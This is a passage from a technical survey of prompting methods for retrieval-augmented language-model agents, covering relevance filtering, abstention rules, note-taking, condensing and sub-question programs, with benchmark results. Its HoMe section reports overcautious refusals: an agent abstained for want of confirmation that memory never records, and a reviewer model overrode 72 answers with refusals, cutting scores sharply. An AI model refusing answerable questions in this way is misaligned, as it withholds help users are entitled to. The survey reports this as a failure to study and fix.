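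A general reminder may not be enough to make a model select the relevant information. Feng, Gan and colleagues told four models to judge whether each preference applied to the request. People correctly marked 86% of the irrelevant preferences as ones to ignore, while the models did so for 6 to 38% (12% for GPT-5). When the models wrote full answers, the reminder did no better than a plain prompt.

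In a more specific procedure, the model imagines how the user would have phrased the request for each way of using a preference, including not using it, and compares that wording with the actual request. For example, a user who wanted strong rhythms at bedtime would probably have said so. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, this method handled 83.4% of preferences correctly, compared with 54.8% for a plain prompt and 24.1% for the reminder.

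Each *PersistBench* request came with about ten memories. A shop with thousands of documents cannot put them all in the prompt, so search must do some of the selecting. The shop has more reason to filter strictly if it uses a small model, because small models can miss correct answers when irrelevant passages surround them.

Filtering each new search would not prevent the mistake with the battery, because the returns policy is already in the context from the customer's earlier question. The software has to clear old results between questions, at the risk of removing something the customer may ask about again, or the model has to leave the policy out of its answer.

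## Instructions about how to treat retrieved text

The simplest way to change how an agent treats retrieved text is to add a rule to its prompt, such as "use only the documents." The model then has to work out how to comply. Roh and Han's stricter instruction to read before answering was a rule of this kind, and it only partly worked. Other rules concern text already in the context.

### Four common rules

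Each of these rules targets one kind of failure and can make another worse.

- Use only the text. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, worded this as "Answer the question using ONLY the provided context." It targets answers from parametric memory that the text contradicts, such as a refund promised because most shops give one. It can increase the harm from false text, because the model may no longer reject a passage that it could recognise as wrong.
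- Prefer the text to your own knowledge. A typical wording would be: if a document contradicts what you know, follow the document. This targets the same failure but lets the model use its memory where the text has no answer. It makes outdated text more dangerous, as the tests by Ahmed and colleagues showed.
- Combine both. The prompt in Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, begins "Based on your own knowledge and retrieved contexts" and tells the model to answer by itself if the text lacks the answer. This targets questions that the model could answer but gives up on after a poor search. It also invites guesses, and a shop's customer could get a typical returns policy instead of the real one.
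- Say so if the text is not enough. Setiawan's version tells the model to abstain "If the context does not contain enough information to answer the question". It targets confident answers from insufficient context, and it can increase refusals when the text is sufficient.

The first two rules should stop the shop's agent from relying on its own idea of a returns policy. None of the four rules helps it choose between the current policy and the outdated one, because both are retrieved text. The rules also don't help it recognize that headphones are audio goods.

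### Asking for the narrator's opinion

Soon after chat models became popular, researchers tried wording prompts so that models would rely more on the text they were given. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) compared instructed prompts, which tell the model to read the context, with opinion-based prompts, which present the text as a narrator's statement and ask what the narrator thinks. For the shop, an opinion-based prompt might read: "The manager wrote the following policy. In the manager's opinion, can a customer get a refund on opened headphones?"

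The idea is that a model may have memorised the answer to a factual question but not this narrator's opinion, so it has to look at the statement. In the paper's experiments, the most effective methods were this wording and counterfactual demonstrations, which are worked examples where the text contradicts a known fact and the answer follows the text.

The opinion wording also changes the correct answer from what is true to what the narrator believes. That suits a returns policy, because the shop decides what its policy is. But if a web page contains an error, a model that follows the prompt will repeat the error as the narrator's belief.

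Later work tried to train the same behavior into the model. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) trains models with reinforcement learning on four kinds of invented context: straightforward, requiring reasoning, inconsistent, and counterfactual. The counterfactual contexts contradict common sense, so a model that relies on memory answers incorrectly.

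### Seven techniques and three kinds of text

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such methods work on text of different quality. It compared prompting with six other techniques on 11 models, from the old GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. The six were further training, having the model judge the text's relevance and check its own answer in separate steps, two ways of suppressing attention heads, and two ways of adjusting next-token probabilities.

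Each question came with gold text, with conflicting text that contradicted the model's memory, or with irrelevant text. The questions came from three datasets:

- CounterFact consists of one-sentence facts. The model has to complete "The White Stripes originated in" after a sentence that names Detroit (gold) or Bristol (conflicting), or after a sentence about a Japanese comic (irrelevant).
- Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, with passages from Wikipedia. The irrelevant passage is the paragraph from the same article that best matches the question without being the annotated answer.
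- DRUID contains claims to fact-check, with evidence from the internet.

The score is called binary context utilisation. With gold or conflicting text, a model scores 1 if it gives the answer the text supports, and 0 otherwise. With irrelevant text, it scores 1 if it gives the same answer as it did without any text. Hagström and colleagues average these scores for each kind of text and define a technique's net gain as the average with the technique minus the average without it.

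The score measures which source controlled the answer, not whether the answer was right. A model scores 1 if it changes its answer from Detroit to Bristol, and also if it repeats a wrong answer when given irrelevant text.

For the prompting technique, Hagström and colleagues collected 12 prompts per dataset, half from people and half from language models, and used a small validation set to select among them for each model. The table shows scores for three of the models, in percent, before and after this selection.

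| Data | Model | Gold text | Conflicting text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-4.1 | 99.3 → 100.0 | 25.7 → 95.6 | 96.0 → 94.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 99.4 → 100.0 | 2.6 → 100.0 | 92.4 → 78.3 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 100.0 → 100.0 | 25.9 → 98.6 | 84.5 → 35.3 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4.1 | 84.2 → 80.7 | 54.2 → 49.2 | 52.2 → 56.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 → 76.7 | 54.7 → 47.0 | 47.3 → 51.0 |
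| | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 76.2 → 75.8 | 65.0 → 66.7 | 31.0 → 29.1 |

On the synthetic facts, a better prompt made the models follow conflicting text almost every time. On Natural Questions, it raised the overall score by only about one point on average across the 11 models, and one small model's 15.3-point gain accounts for all of that increase. On DRUID, the selected prompt raised GPT-4.1's score on conflicting evidence by 13.7 points but lowered GPT-4.1 mini's by 7.1. DRUID has only about 17 cases with irrelevant evidence, too few to support any conclusion about them.

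Part of the large gain on synthetic facts comes from a weak default prompt. The default for CounterFact contained only the sentence to complete, while the defaults for the other two datasets already contained instructions and worked examples. The large gains therefore reflect adding a first instruction, and the small ones reflect rewriting an adequate prompt. Hagström and colleagues wonder whether some of the more elaborate techniques only make up for poor prompting.

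The benchmark scores this jump as an improvement, but it also lowered accuracy because the conflicting sentences are false. GPT-4.1 mini gave the true answer to 95.3% of these questions before prompting and to none of them afterwards, while GPT-4.1 fell from 72.7% to 4.4%.

### Why gains on one kind of text cost something on another

Hagström and colleagues measure faithfulness as the average score on gold and conflicting text, and robustness as the score on irrelevant text. A technique that makes a model rely more, or less, on all retrieved text improves one at the expense of the other.

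The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, which has no training in following instructions, shows this in both directions on the synthetic facts.

| Technique | Followed conflicting text | Kept its answer beside irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 79.0% |
| Suppress the attention heads that promote memory | 96.3% | 16.7% |
| Blend the predictions made with and without the text | 2.3% | 92.7% |
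| Best prompt | 97.8% | 81.3% |

Suppressing the heads barely changed the average over all three kinds of text (70.5% before, 70.3% after). The prompt improved both columns, and across the study prompting avoided the steep losses of the more specialised methods. But the instruction-tuned version of the same model lost 49 points on irrelevant text with its selected prompt, so prompting can involve the same trade-off. No technique did well on all three kinds of text.

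A developer can't choose the right technique for each question, because nobody knows in advance whether the search will return good, false or irrelevant text. Faithfulness to the retrieved text matters more for a company that controls its documents, while an agent that searches the open web needs more robustness to false or irrelevant text.

### Adding the model's own answer

The rule to combine both sources is meant to get the benefits of each. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested it with ordinary search results instead of edited passages. They asked 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,500 questions, with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages in three orders. They measured how often answers with retrieval were at least as good as answers without it, how often answers with more passages were at least as good as answers with fewer, and how much the order of the passages affected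 the answers.

All the models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. The first measure, the no-degradation rate, favors weak models because any question a model gets wrong without documents counts as a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without documents and gets 14 of those wrong after retrieval. Its no-degradation rate is 86%, although it lost more than a quarter of its correct answers. Cao and colleagues found that larger models often scored lower on this measure, because they had more correct answers to lose. Mistral Large lost correct answers on about 14% of all the questions. Keeping them would have raised its accuracy with retrieval by about 12 points.

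They compared three strategies:

- The plain prompt contained the rule to combine both sources and all the passages.
- The second strategy first asked the model for an answer without documents, then put that answer into the prompt next to the passages.
- The third had the model select the relevant passages first and answer from those alone.

Only the second consistently improved robustness. A model that could see its earlier answer changed its answer less often when the passages varied. But for some models, the best accuracy they reached with any number of passages fell, because the draft also discourages the model from switching when the draft is wrong and the passages are right. This would be a bad trade for the shop, because a draft written without the documents would contain a typical returns policy, and the software would place it next to the real one.

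Selecting passages did not help. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because real search results are harder to sort than the artificial noise that earlier work used to test the method.

All three strategies included the rule to combine the sources, so the study shows the effect of adding a draft, not of the rule. Its good results also depend on Wikipedia, where most passages are correct and trusting them rarely harms a model's answers. Yang and colleagues found far more damage when they falsified every search result.

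### Telling the model to abstain

Setiawan tested instructions to abstain on text of controlled quality. The models were Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They answered 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with five passages in up to four versions:

- supportive, with gold passages in all five places, repeated where necessary;
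- degraded, with gold passages in three places and related passages without the answer in the other two;
- missing, with five related passages that lack the answer;
- misleading, with one gold passage edited to support a wrong answer, among four passages without any.

For example, in a passage about the singer of "I'm gonna run away from you", the edit changes Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. Software could make a clean edit for 532 of the 1,000 questions. The models should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the other two.

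Setiawan compared five policies, of which the first three are instructions and the last two are software checks. The table shows how often the models answered, averaged over the three models and two question sets.

| Policy | Text missing | Text misleading | Text supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the context | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| The same, and abstain if the context is not enough | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
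| The same, and reason about whether it is enough first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if a confident answer from memory differs | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a second model finds that a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

When the answer was missing, the instruction to abstain worked almost perfectly. There was little room for improvement, because even the first policy's prompt listed "abstain" as one of two permitted decisions in the required output format. When the text was misleading, the models still answered 41.6% of the time. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct.

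The instruction also turned 378 answers based on supportive passages into refusals. Of those answers, 54.2% had been wrong, so refusing was an improvement, but the other 45.8% had been right. With degraded text, the models declined 8.7% of the questions that they had answered correctly with five gold passages.

Reasoning first made little difference, because the models considered whether the text was enough to answer the question, and the edited passage was enough even though its answer was wrong. The software checks caught more of the misleading passages by comparing the text with the model's memory. But they also discarded a third to a half of the correct answers, because a small model's memory is often wrong.

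A model that follows the prompt can't succeed in the misleading condition. The prompt tells the model to use only the context, and the context names Anne Archer, so a person who had never heard of the song would give the same answer. By Joren and colleagues' definition, that context is sufficient. Without documents, the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly, so in most cases they had no way to notice the edit.

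The HotpotQA results probably understate the problem. The models abstained far more often there than on Natural Questions, but they may have done so because a fact was missing. Each HotpotQA question needs two gold passages, and the misleading condition supplies only one of them, in edited form. This explanation is simpler than Setiawan's, which suggests that an edit becomes visible because it breaks the chain of facts in a multi-hop question. On Natural Questions, where one passage is enough, the models still answered 63% of the time with the instruction to abstain, compared with 81% without it.

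### Questions that the text answers only in part

A customer often asks several things at once, and the documents may cover only some of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this in a small pilot with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 30 cases paired a three-part question with reference material covering one, two or all three parts. One question asks whether an applicant for a UK visa must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the payment covers the family. If the material covers the first and third parts but not the second, a model could easily conclude without support that healthcare is free for the whole family.

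In the default condition, the prompt described the model as an advisory assistant and supplied the reference material. In the other, Mohammadi added the sentence "Answer only from the reference material above" and another telling the model to say so when the material does not cover part of the question. A language model judged each part of each answer.

| Outcome | Claude Haiku 4.5: default | With the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B: default | With the instruction |
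|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered part: made an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered part: answered but added an unsupported claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered part: did not answer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The instruction removed nearly all the gap-filling and caused unnecessary refusals only in the smaller model. The default figures therefore mostly reflect the lack of instructions on how to use the material. The judge also marked claims as unsupported when the model added them from its own knowledge, even if they were true.

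With the instruction, the remaining errors were mostly exaggerations of the material. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "no", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The headphones agent could make the same kind of error by shortening "30 days, except opened audio goods" to "yes, within 30 days", which uses only the text but still gives the customer a wrong promise.

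These exaggerations are hard to count. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found additions in 17% of the covered parts for Claude Haiku and 19% for Llama, compared with 2% and 8% under the first judge. A difference between the models in the default condition, which had seemed clear under the first judge, also disappeared. Mohammadi labelled a sample by hand and agreed with the stronger judge on 22 of 30 parts. The drop in gap-filling is much too large for a change of judge to explain, but it was measured on 30 cases that one person wrote.

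### Which answering rules survived in a tuned system

Developers usually add rules one at a time, after each complaint. *HoMe* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail which rules were kept when software did the tuning. Its agents automatically improve an assistant's memory system by tracing each failed test question to its cause, editing the code or prompts, and testing again.

HoMe tested an agent on a benchmark of questions about past conversations and found cases where it had read the right note but still gave a wrong answer. In some, the agent abstained because it lacked confirmation that the user had completed something, though the memory would never record such confirmation. In others, it corrected a false premise in the question and then supplied the requested value anyway.

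HoMe changed its answering rules to address such cases. The rules instructed the agent to convert relative times to dates, use newer records for the current state, keep different people and things distinct, and reject the requested value when the question's premise was false. HoMe later removed the rules that no failed case supported, because the agent processes every line of the prompt again at each step.

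This is weak evidence that the surviving rules raise accuracy. HoMe changed the search, the stored notes and the rules together, and the final gain on this benchmark, from 88.8% to 91.6%, could be due to chance. The account is more useful for its list of errors, since each surviving rule describes a specific mistake and what to do instead.

General instructions to be cautious did worse. Xu and colleagues also ran MemPro, an earlier automatic tuner that changed only prompts and settings. One of its versions added six lines that required direct evidence, discouraged combining loosely related fragments and favoured abstaining when uncertain. The score on the tuning questions fell from 65.9% to 60.5%. MemPro went back to the previous version and tried rules that let the model combine evidence but told it to withhold unsupported details. That version scored 66.6%, about the same as before either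 change.

In another HoMe run, a second model reviewed the retrieved evidence and could replace the agent's answer with a refusal. It did so on 72 of 200 questions, and the average score on those questions fell from 58.6% to 10.1%. It replaced the answers to 18 of the 20 questions about the order of events, whose answers don't appear in any single record. The reviewer saw at most 3,000 characters of each file, so it sometimes judged the evidence insufficient without seeing all of it. HoMe removed the override.

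Both failures come from requiring the retrieved text to state the answer. A model that follows this requirement strictly will refuse multi-hop questions even when the context contains all the facts it needs. For example, if the shop's policy has an exception for audio goods but never mentions headphones, the agent would not apply the exception to headphones.

### Can an instruction improve the model's judgement?

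Rules like "use only the context" or "treat the context with caution" are limited, the usual argument goes, because they apply to all the retrieved text. To follow a good passage and reject a bad one, the model has to notice some difference between them, and the rule doesn't describe that difference. By this argument, an instruction can make a model trust its context more or less, but it can't enable the model to tell good text from bad.

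Setiawan's results on Natural Questions fit this well. The instruction to abstain lowered the share of questions Phi-4-mini answered from 81.7% to 43.1% with misleading text, but also from 89.0% to 56.2% with supportive text. Llama-3.1-8B's share fell from 82.7% to 74.3% with misleading text and from 94.4% to 89.4% with supportive text. Most of the apparent caution about false text was a general reluctance to answer, since the instruction widened the gap between the two conditions by only 6 points for Phi and 3 for Llama. Even this widening may not reflect better judgement, because about one in ten sampled edits to the Natural Questions text was visibly broken, such as one that replaced the Dutch Empire with Samuel Adams Brewery.

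Two other results count against the argument as stated, because in each the model treated two kinds of text differently after an instruction, which a uniform change in trust can't explain. GPT-4.1 learned from a prompt to follow conflicting synthetic facts while still ignoring irrelevant ones. Mohammadi's instruction stopped Claude Haiku from filling gaps without making it withhold anything the material covered.

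In all these cases, the model could already tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones. When Hagström and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly whether a passage was relevant, it recognised all the irrelevant synthetic facts, which concern a different subject. On Natural Questions, where the irrelevant paragraph comes from the right article, it recognised only 47.5% of them. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because about 14% of these paragraphs may contain the answer. On Natural Questions, the selected prompt made GPT-4.1 more robust but less faithful, as we would expect from this argument.

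A model's judgement of relevance can also depend on its memory. GPT-4.1 mini called 44% of the conflicting synthetic facts irrelevant. Models typically reasoned that the text was wrong and therefore irrelevant, even when instructed to ignore what they knew. A rule to disregard irrelevant text could thus lead a model to discard a correction.

The argument holds in a narrower form. An instruction can make a model draw a distinction that it can draw but doesn't by default, such as whether the text covers a question at all. It can't help much when telling similar-looking passages apart requires outside knowledge. This is also why the medical prompt that told a model to use the evidence supporting the correct answer was circular.

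However, an instruction can supply the missing knowledge. Naming the authoritative report worked for Zhang and colleagues' simulation agents, and stating when an old rule expired worked for the larger models that Ahmed and colleagues tested. These instructions worked because whoever wrote the prompt knew which text was right and included that information.

A general rule to check retrieved text against facts learned in training might work better for larger models, because they have learned more facts. Setiawan tested only small models and leaves this open. For the song, a larger model may well recall Tami Lynn. General knowledge would not help with the shop's two returns policies, because a model's training doesn't include which one the shop still applies.

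## Prompts that make the model work through the evidence before answering

An instruction such as "use only the documents" sets a goal but doesn't give the steps for reaching it. A developer can prescribe those steps, for example by having the agent copy out the returns rule before it decides about a refund. A developer can also change the evidence by shortening it or adding an example of how to apply it.

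Prescribed steps can help because the model's own output becomes part of its context. Once the agent has written "opened audio goods may be exchanged but not refunded", that sentence is right before the answer instead of thousands of words back. Mistakes carry forward in the same way, so if the agent copies the 14-day limit from the outdated policy, that limit becomes the text nearest the answer.

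### Quoting the relevant lines first

A prompt of this kind might read:

> Copy, word for word, every sentence in the documents that bears on the question, and name the document it comes from. Then answer from those sentences. If there are none, say so.

Asking the model to quote the relevant evidence before answering separates finding the evidence from deciding what it means. This is meant to help the model find answers it would otherwise miss in long documents. It also makes answering from memory harder, because the model has to produce wording that only the document contains. The quotes usually add a few dozen words to each answer.

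Software can check a quotation, but not a summary, by searching the document for the same string. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) used a related check on financial questions. Their software rejects an answer that cites a nonexistent source or contains numbers that do not come from the evidence.

A page reference is a weaker safeguard than a quotation. In the *VELD-QA* tests, two older Gemini models often cited the correct page and still took the wrong value from it. Copying the whole line would at least put the value next to its label.

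The main risk is that the model does not copy a sentence it needs. If it copies the 30-day rule but not the exception, it answers from the rule alone. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found no gain in robustness when models first selected the relevant passages and then answered only from those. Copying sentences differs from selecting passages, but both discard text before the model has worked out what it needs. A final instruction to check the answer against the full documents would reduce this risk.

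### A note on each passage

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, had the model write about every passage, including the useless ones. Their prompt has five steps:

1. Read the question and five Wikipedia passages.
2. Write notes that summarise the key points of the passages.
3. Discuss how relevant the passages are to the question.
4. If some are relevant, answer briefly from them.
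5. If none is relevant, answer without them.

The method targets passages that seem to answer the question but don't. In one example, the question was when the United States last hosted the Summer Olympics. A search returned a passage on Chicago's bid for the 2016 games and another that gave 1996 as the last time the country hosted. The standard model answered 2016. The model that took notes wrote that the first passage did not mention whether the bid had succeeded, and answered 1996.

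The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on three sets of factual questions.

| Prompt | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 54.0% | 74.2% | 56.2% | 61.5% |
| Documents, brief answer | 61.8% | 70.6% | 56.8% | 63.1% |
| Documents, think step by step | 63.6% | 71.2% | 58.4% | 64.4% |
| Documents, notes first | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.8% | 65.7% |

Notes added 2.6 points to the plain prompt, but telling the model to think step by step added half as much. On Natural Questions and WebQ, the two methods were within half a point. Notes were clearly better only on TriviaQA, where the documents had lowered GPT-4's accuracy and notes restored it to about the level without documents. This suggests the notes mostly helped the model discard bad passages, which is what the fifth step tells it to do. The scoring may also favour notes, because it accepts any output that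 contains the right answer, and a longer output is more likely to contain it.

Yu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 sets of notes written by GPT-4. When every passage was irrelevant, note-taking raised the trained model's score from 39.7% to 47.7%. When every passage was relevant, it added only 2.7 points. These gains come from training and don't show what the prompt alone would do for a small model.

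The notes increased the time per answer from 0.6 to 12.0 seconds. A model trained without notes half of the time answered at the original speed and kept most of the benefit, but developers who can't train the model can't use this approach.

### Condensing documents before they enter the reasoning

Notes leave the original passages in the context. In Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), *Search-o1*, the documents never enter the model's main line of reasoning at all. The system works as follows:

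1. The model reasons about the problem until it lacks a fact, and writes a search query.
2. The software pauses the reasoning and fetches documents.
3. A separate call to the same model receives the documents, the query and the reasoning so far. It analyses the documents and then writes a short passage with the information that the reasoning needs.
4. The software inserts only that passage, and the model resumes.

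Li, Dong and colleagues call the third step Reason-in-Documents. It targets two problems. Long documents interrupt a chain of reasoning with irrelevant text, and models trained heavily on reasoning may have lost some of their ability to understand long documents. On hard science questions, the model they studied wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on average, which they took as a sign that it lacked knowledge. Searching once at the start helped little because each step needed different facts. They report strong results for the full system in science, mathematics, programming and six sets of general questions.

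Each search requires an additional model call to process the documents and the earlier reasoning, but this keeps search results from piling up in the main context. That should matter most on long runs, where Xia, Wang and colleagues got a large gain from deleting old results.

Condensing can also permanently lose the decisive detail, as when the memory system dropped the threshold of 8 from its notes on Thorne. The separate call selects information according to the current query, which may be too narrow. If the shop's agent searches for "deadline for returning headphones", a faithful summary is "30 days". The summary can omit the exception for opened audio goods because that exception doesn't concern the deadline. An instruction to keep every condition and exception with its rule would make this less likely.

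### Pairing a rule with a worked application

A model can have the exception in front of it and still not see that it covers headphones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAG+*, address such application failures by storing an example with every piece of knowledge. For the shop, the entry might be:

> **Rule:** Opened audio goods may be exchanged but not refunded.
> **Application:** A customer opened a pair of earphones and wants a refund after ten days. Earphones are audio goods and this pair has been opened, so the shop offers an exchange.

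Before anyone asks a question, a language model writes an example of each rule being applied, or software matches each rule to existing cases. When a question comes in, the search finds rules as usual, and the software adds each rule's example. The prompt lists each rule with its example, tells the model to use them as guidance, and ends with the question.

| Questions | Model | Rules only | Rules with applications |
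|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentencing | Qwen2.5-72B | 76.5% | 83.0% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 70.5% | 76.0% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-72B | 75.0% | 75.4% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| Numerical analysis | Qwen2.5-72B | 70.5% | 73.7% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.8% | 84.7% |

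The biggest gain was 13.5 points, for Llama 3.3 70B on sentencing with a search that uses a graph of linked facts. But that search had lowered the model's score from 51.5% without documents to 38.5%, so the applications only brought it back to 52.0%. A few combinations lost accuracy, such as Qwen2.5-7B on medicine, which fell from 59.2% to 57.6%.

The sentencing results are the most relevant to a returns policy because sentencing and handling returns both involve applying written rules to cases. But all 200 sentencing questions concerned a single article of Chinese criminal law, on intentional injury, and had three possible answers, so one good example could help with nearly every question. A shop with a hundred rules would need a good example for each to get the same effect.

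In one sentencing case, a defendant had beaten a man with a baseball bat and caused a minor injury, for which the law allows at most three years in prison. Given only the law, Qwen3-32B quoted this limit but chose three to ten years, on the grounds that using a weapon deserved more. With the worked application, it chose the correct range, but its explanation wrongly stated that the defendant had not carried a weapon.

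The examples also helped somewhat without the rules. On sentencing, Qwen2.5-14B scored 74.0% with neither rules nor examples, 76.5% with examples only, 78.5% with rules only and 82.5% with both. On medicine, it did best with examples only, at 70.6%, though the differences were small.

A model took about six hours on eight processors to write the examples for 451 articles of law, and adding them makes each prompt longer. Wang and colleagues warn that these examples may contain errors or not match their rules. A shop could have someone check the few dozen examples that matter.

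*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a related method that supplies the example while the model is reasoning. Software inserts a sentence into the model's thoughts that begins "Now, let me search for a similar basic problem", uses the model's next sentence as the search query, and then inserts a solved problem with its procedure. According to the paper, Search-o1's approach takes a lot of computation because the model reasons at length before it searches, and it is better suited to missing facts than to missing methods.

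### Splitting a question into sub-questions

Multi-hop questions suit a different procedure, in which the model breaks the question into parts and answers each from its own search. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code*, turned this into a computer program. Their system, PyRAG, takes these steps:

1. A model splits the question into simple ones. "Who is older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II?" becomes two questions about birth dates.
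2. A second model writes a short Python program that searches for each sub-question, has a model answer it from the passages, and stores the answer under a name.
3. The computer runs the program. Later searches can use stored answers.
4. In the last step, the answering model gets the stored facts, followed by the original question word for word.

The prompt for the answering model requires a short phrase, a citation for each passage used, and "unknown" if the passages do not support an answer. If the model returns "unknown", the software repeats the search with ten passages instead of five. If the program crashes, the second model gets the error message and rewrites the program.

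The method aims to keep agents from losing or confusing intermediate facts. An agent that keeps its findings in running text may mistake John William Henry II for Henry II of England. A program stores each finding under its own name, much like the evidence ledger that Lin and colleagues used to score agents. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 30.8% over five sets of questions, compared with 19.0% for a single search and 26.2% for the best earlier stepwise method. With the 72-billion-parameter version, it averaged 40.9%, compared with 26.5% for a single search and 36.3% for the best earlier stepwise method.

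Some of this gain comes from finding more evidence, because each sub-question gets its own search. Scores stayed low on the hardest questions, reaching 11.8% on MuSiQue with the small model. The method made 3.7 model calls per question instead of one.

PyRAG's clearest new kind of error occurs when one step returns "unknown" and the next step treats that word as an answer. One question asked for the 2001 population of the city in which Kirton End is located. The program correctly found that Kirton End is in Kirton, Lincolnshire, but the next step, finding which city that belongs to, returned "unknown" even after the larger search. The program stored the word as the city's name and searched for the population of "unknown" in the 2001 census. It reported 12,790, a figure from a passage about an unrelated place. The expected answer was 35,124.

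A model that wrote "I could not find the city" in its own reasoning might have detected that the city was missing. The program had no rule for this case, so the next step treated a statement that evidence was missing as evidence. Shi and colleagues suggest replacing the word with a structured signal that the program can recognise. Software that passes notes or summaries between models has the same weakness if it doesn't check for empty results.

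The model also made errors when it had all the facts it needed. In one run, the stored answers were that Henry Roth was not from England and that Robert Erskine Childers was, but when asked which of them was from England, the model answered "Neither". In another, it confirmed that two universities were both private and then answered that they were not. One line of code can make such a comparison reliably. When a question asked how old an actress was in a film, code subtracted 1910 from 1939. The shop's software could likewise count the 26 days between purchase and request.

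It is unclear which step causes most of PyRAG's errors. Shi and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers. In the paper's text, they attribute roughly half to searches that missed the evidence, but in a chart caption they attribute about 95% to the answering model. Only the share they attribute to faulty programs, about 5%, is the same in both places.

### Eight methods against a plain prompt

Each of these methods beat a baseline in the study that introduced it. *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhao, Shao et al., 2024) compared eight prompting methods under the same conditions. It used three models (Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini), three sets of 2,000 factual questions, and three sets of at most 200 Python tasks for which the search returned software documentation.

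The table shows GPT-4o mini's results. The top row is its accuracy with a plain prompt, and the other rows are changes in percentage points.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoNaLa (code) | DS1000 (code) | PNE (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.2% | 84.1% | 49.4% | 41.7% | 43.9% | 69.5% |
| Add solved examples | −2.2 | +1.9 | −4.6 | +8.3 | −21.0 | +3.6 |
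| Stress that the task is important | +0.9 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +4.7 | −6.3 | 0.0 |
| Examples with step-by-step reasoning | −3.9 | −0.4 | −3.1 | +4.7 | −25.4 | +7.1 |
| "Think step by step", no examples | +0.9 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +3.5 | −7.0 | −3.6 |
| Split into sub-problems | −4.9 | +0.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −23.5 | +6.5 |
| Make a plan, then follow it | −3.1 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +3.5 | −6.3 | −3.6 |
| Criticise the answer, then revise it | +2.0 | +1.5 | −0.3 | −6.0 | −28.0 | +0.6 |
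| A note on each passage | −4.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 | −10.7 | −17.8 | −4.2 |

No method added more than 2.0 points on factual questions. With Llama 2, none of the eight methods beat the plain prompt on any of the three question sets, and with GPT-3.5 only 4 of the 24 combinations of method and question set did. The gains on code were larger. Examples with step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 2 from 21.4% to 41.7% on CoNaLa, where solutions are one line long. But on DS1000, where tasks are longer and need more functions, every method made GPT-4o mini worse.

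Zhao, Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work involved. To answer most factual questions, the model has to find a statement, but to write code it has to turn documentation into something that runs. A question about returns falls in between, because the agent has to find a rule and then apply it.

They also repeated the test with two other search methods and concluded that the choice of search hardly matters, but their figures for factual questions don't quite fit that conclusion. With keyword search, notes on each passage raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 83.6% to 90.4% on TriviaQA and from 46.3% to 50.7% on HotpotQA. With the search used in the table, the gains were 1.3 and 0.1 points. Developers should therefore retest a prompt when they change the search method.

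The averages don't show how many individual answers changed. When GPT-4o mini made a plan before answering HotpotQA questions, it got 8.6% of them newly right and 7.7% newly wrong, a net gain of under one point. Stressing the importance of the task changed far fewer answers (2.4% newly right, 1.2% newly wrong), so random variation between runs probably explains few of the changes from planning.

### When extra steps pay

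Suppose a plain prompt answers a share *p* of questions correctly. A stepwise prompt fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and breaks a share *b* of the right ones. It raises accuracy when

*f* · (1 − *p*) > *b* · *p*, which is the same as *p* < *f* / (*f* + *b*).

In a hypothetical example, the steps fix 40% of the plain prompt's wrong answers and break 5% of its right ones. On hard questions, where the plain prompt gets 50 of 100 right, the steps fix 20 answers and break 2.5, a net gain of 17.5. On easy questions, where it gets 95 of 100 right, they fix 2 and break almost 5, a net loss of almost 3. The same prompt therefore helps on the hard questions and hurts on the easy ones, even if the model follows it equally well on both.

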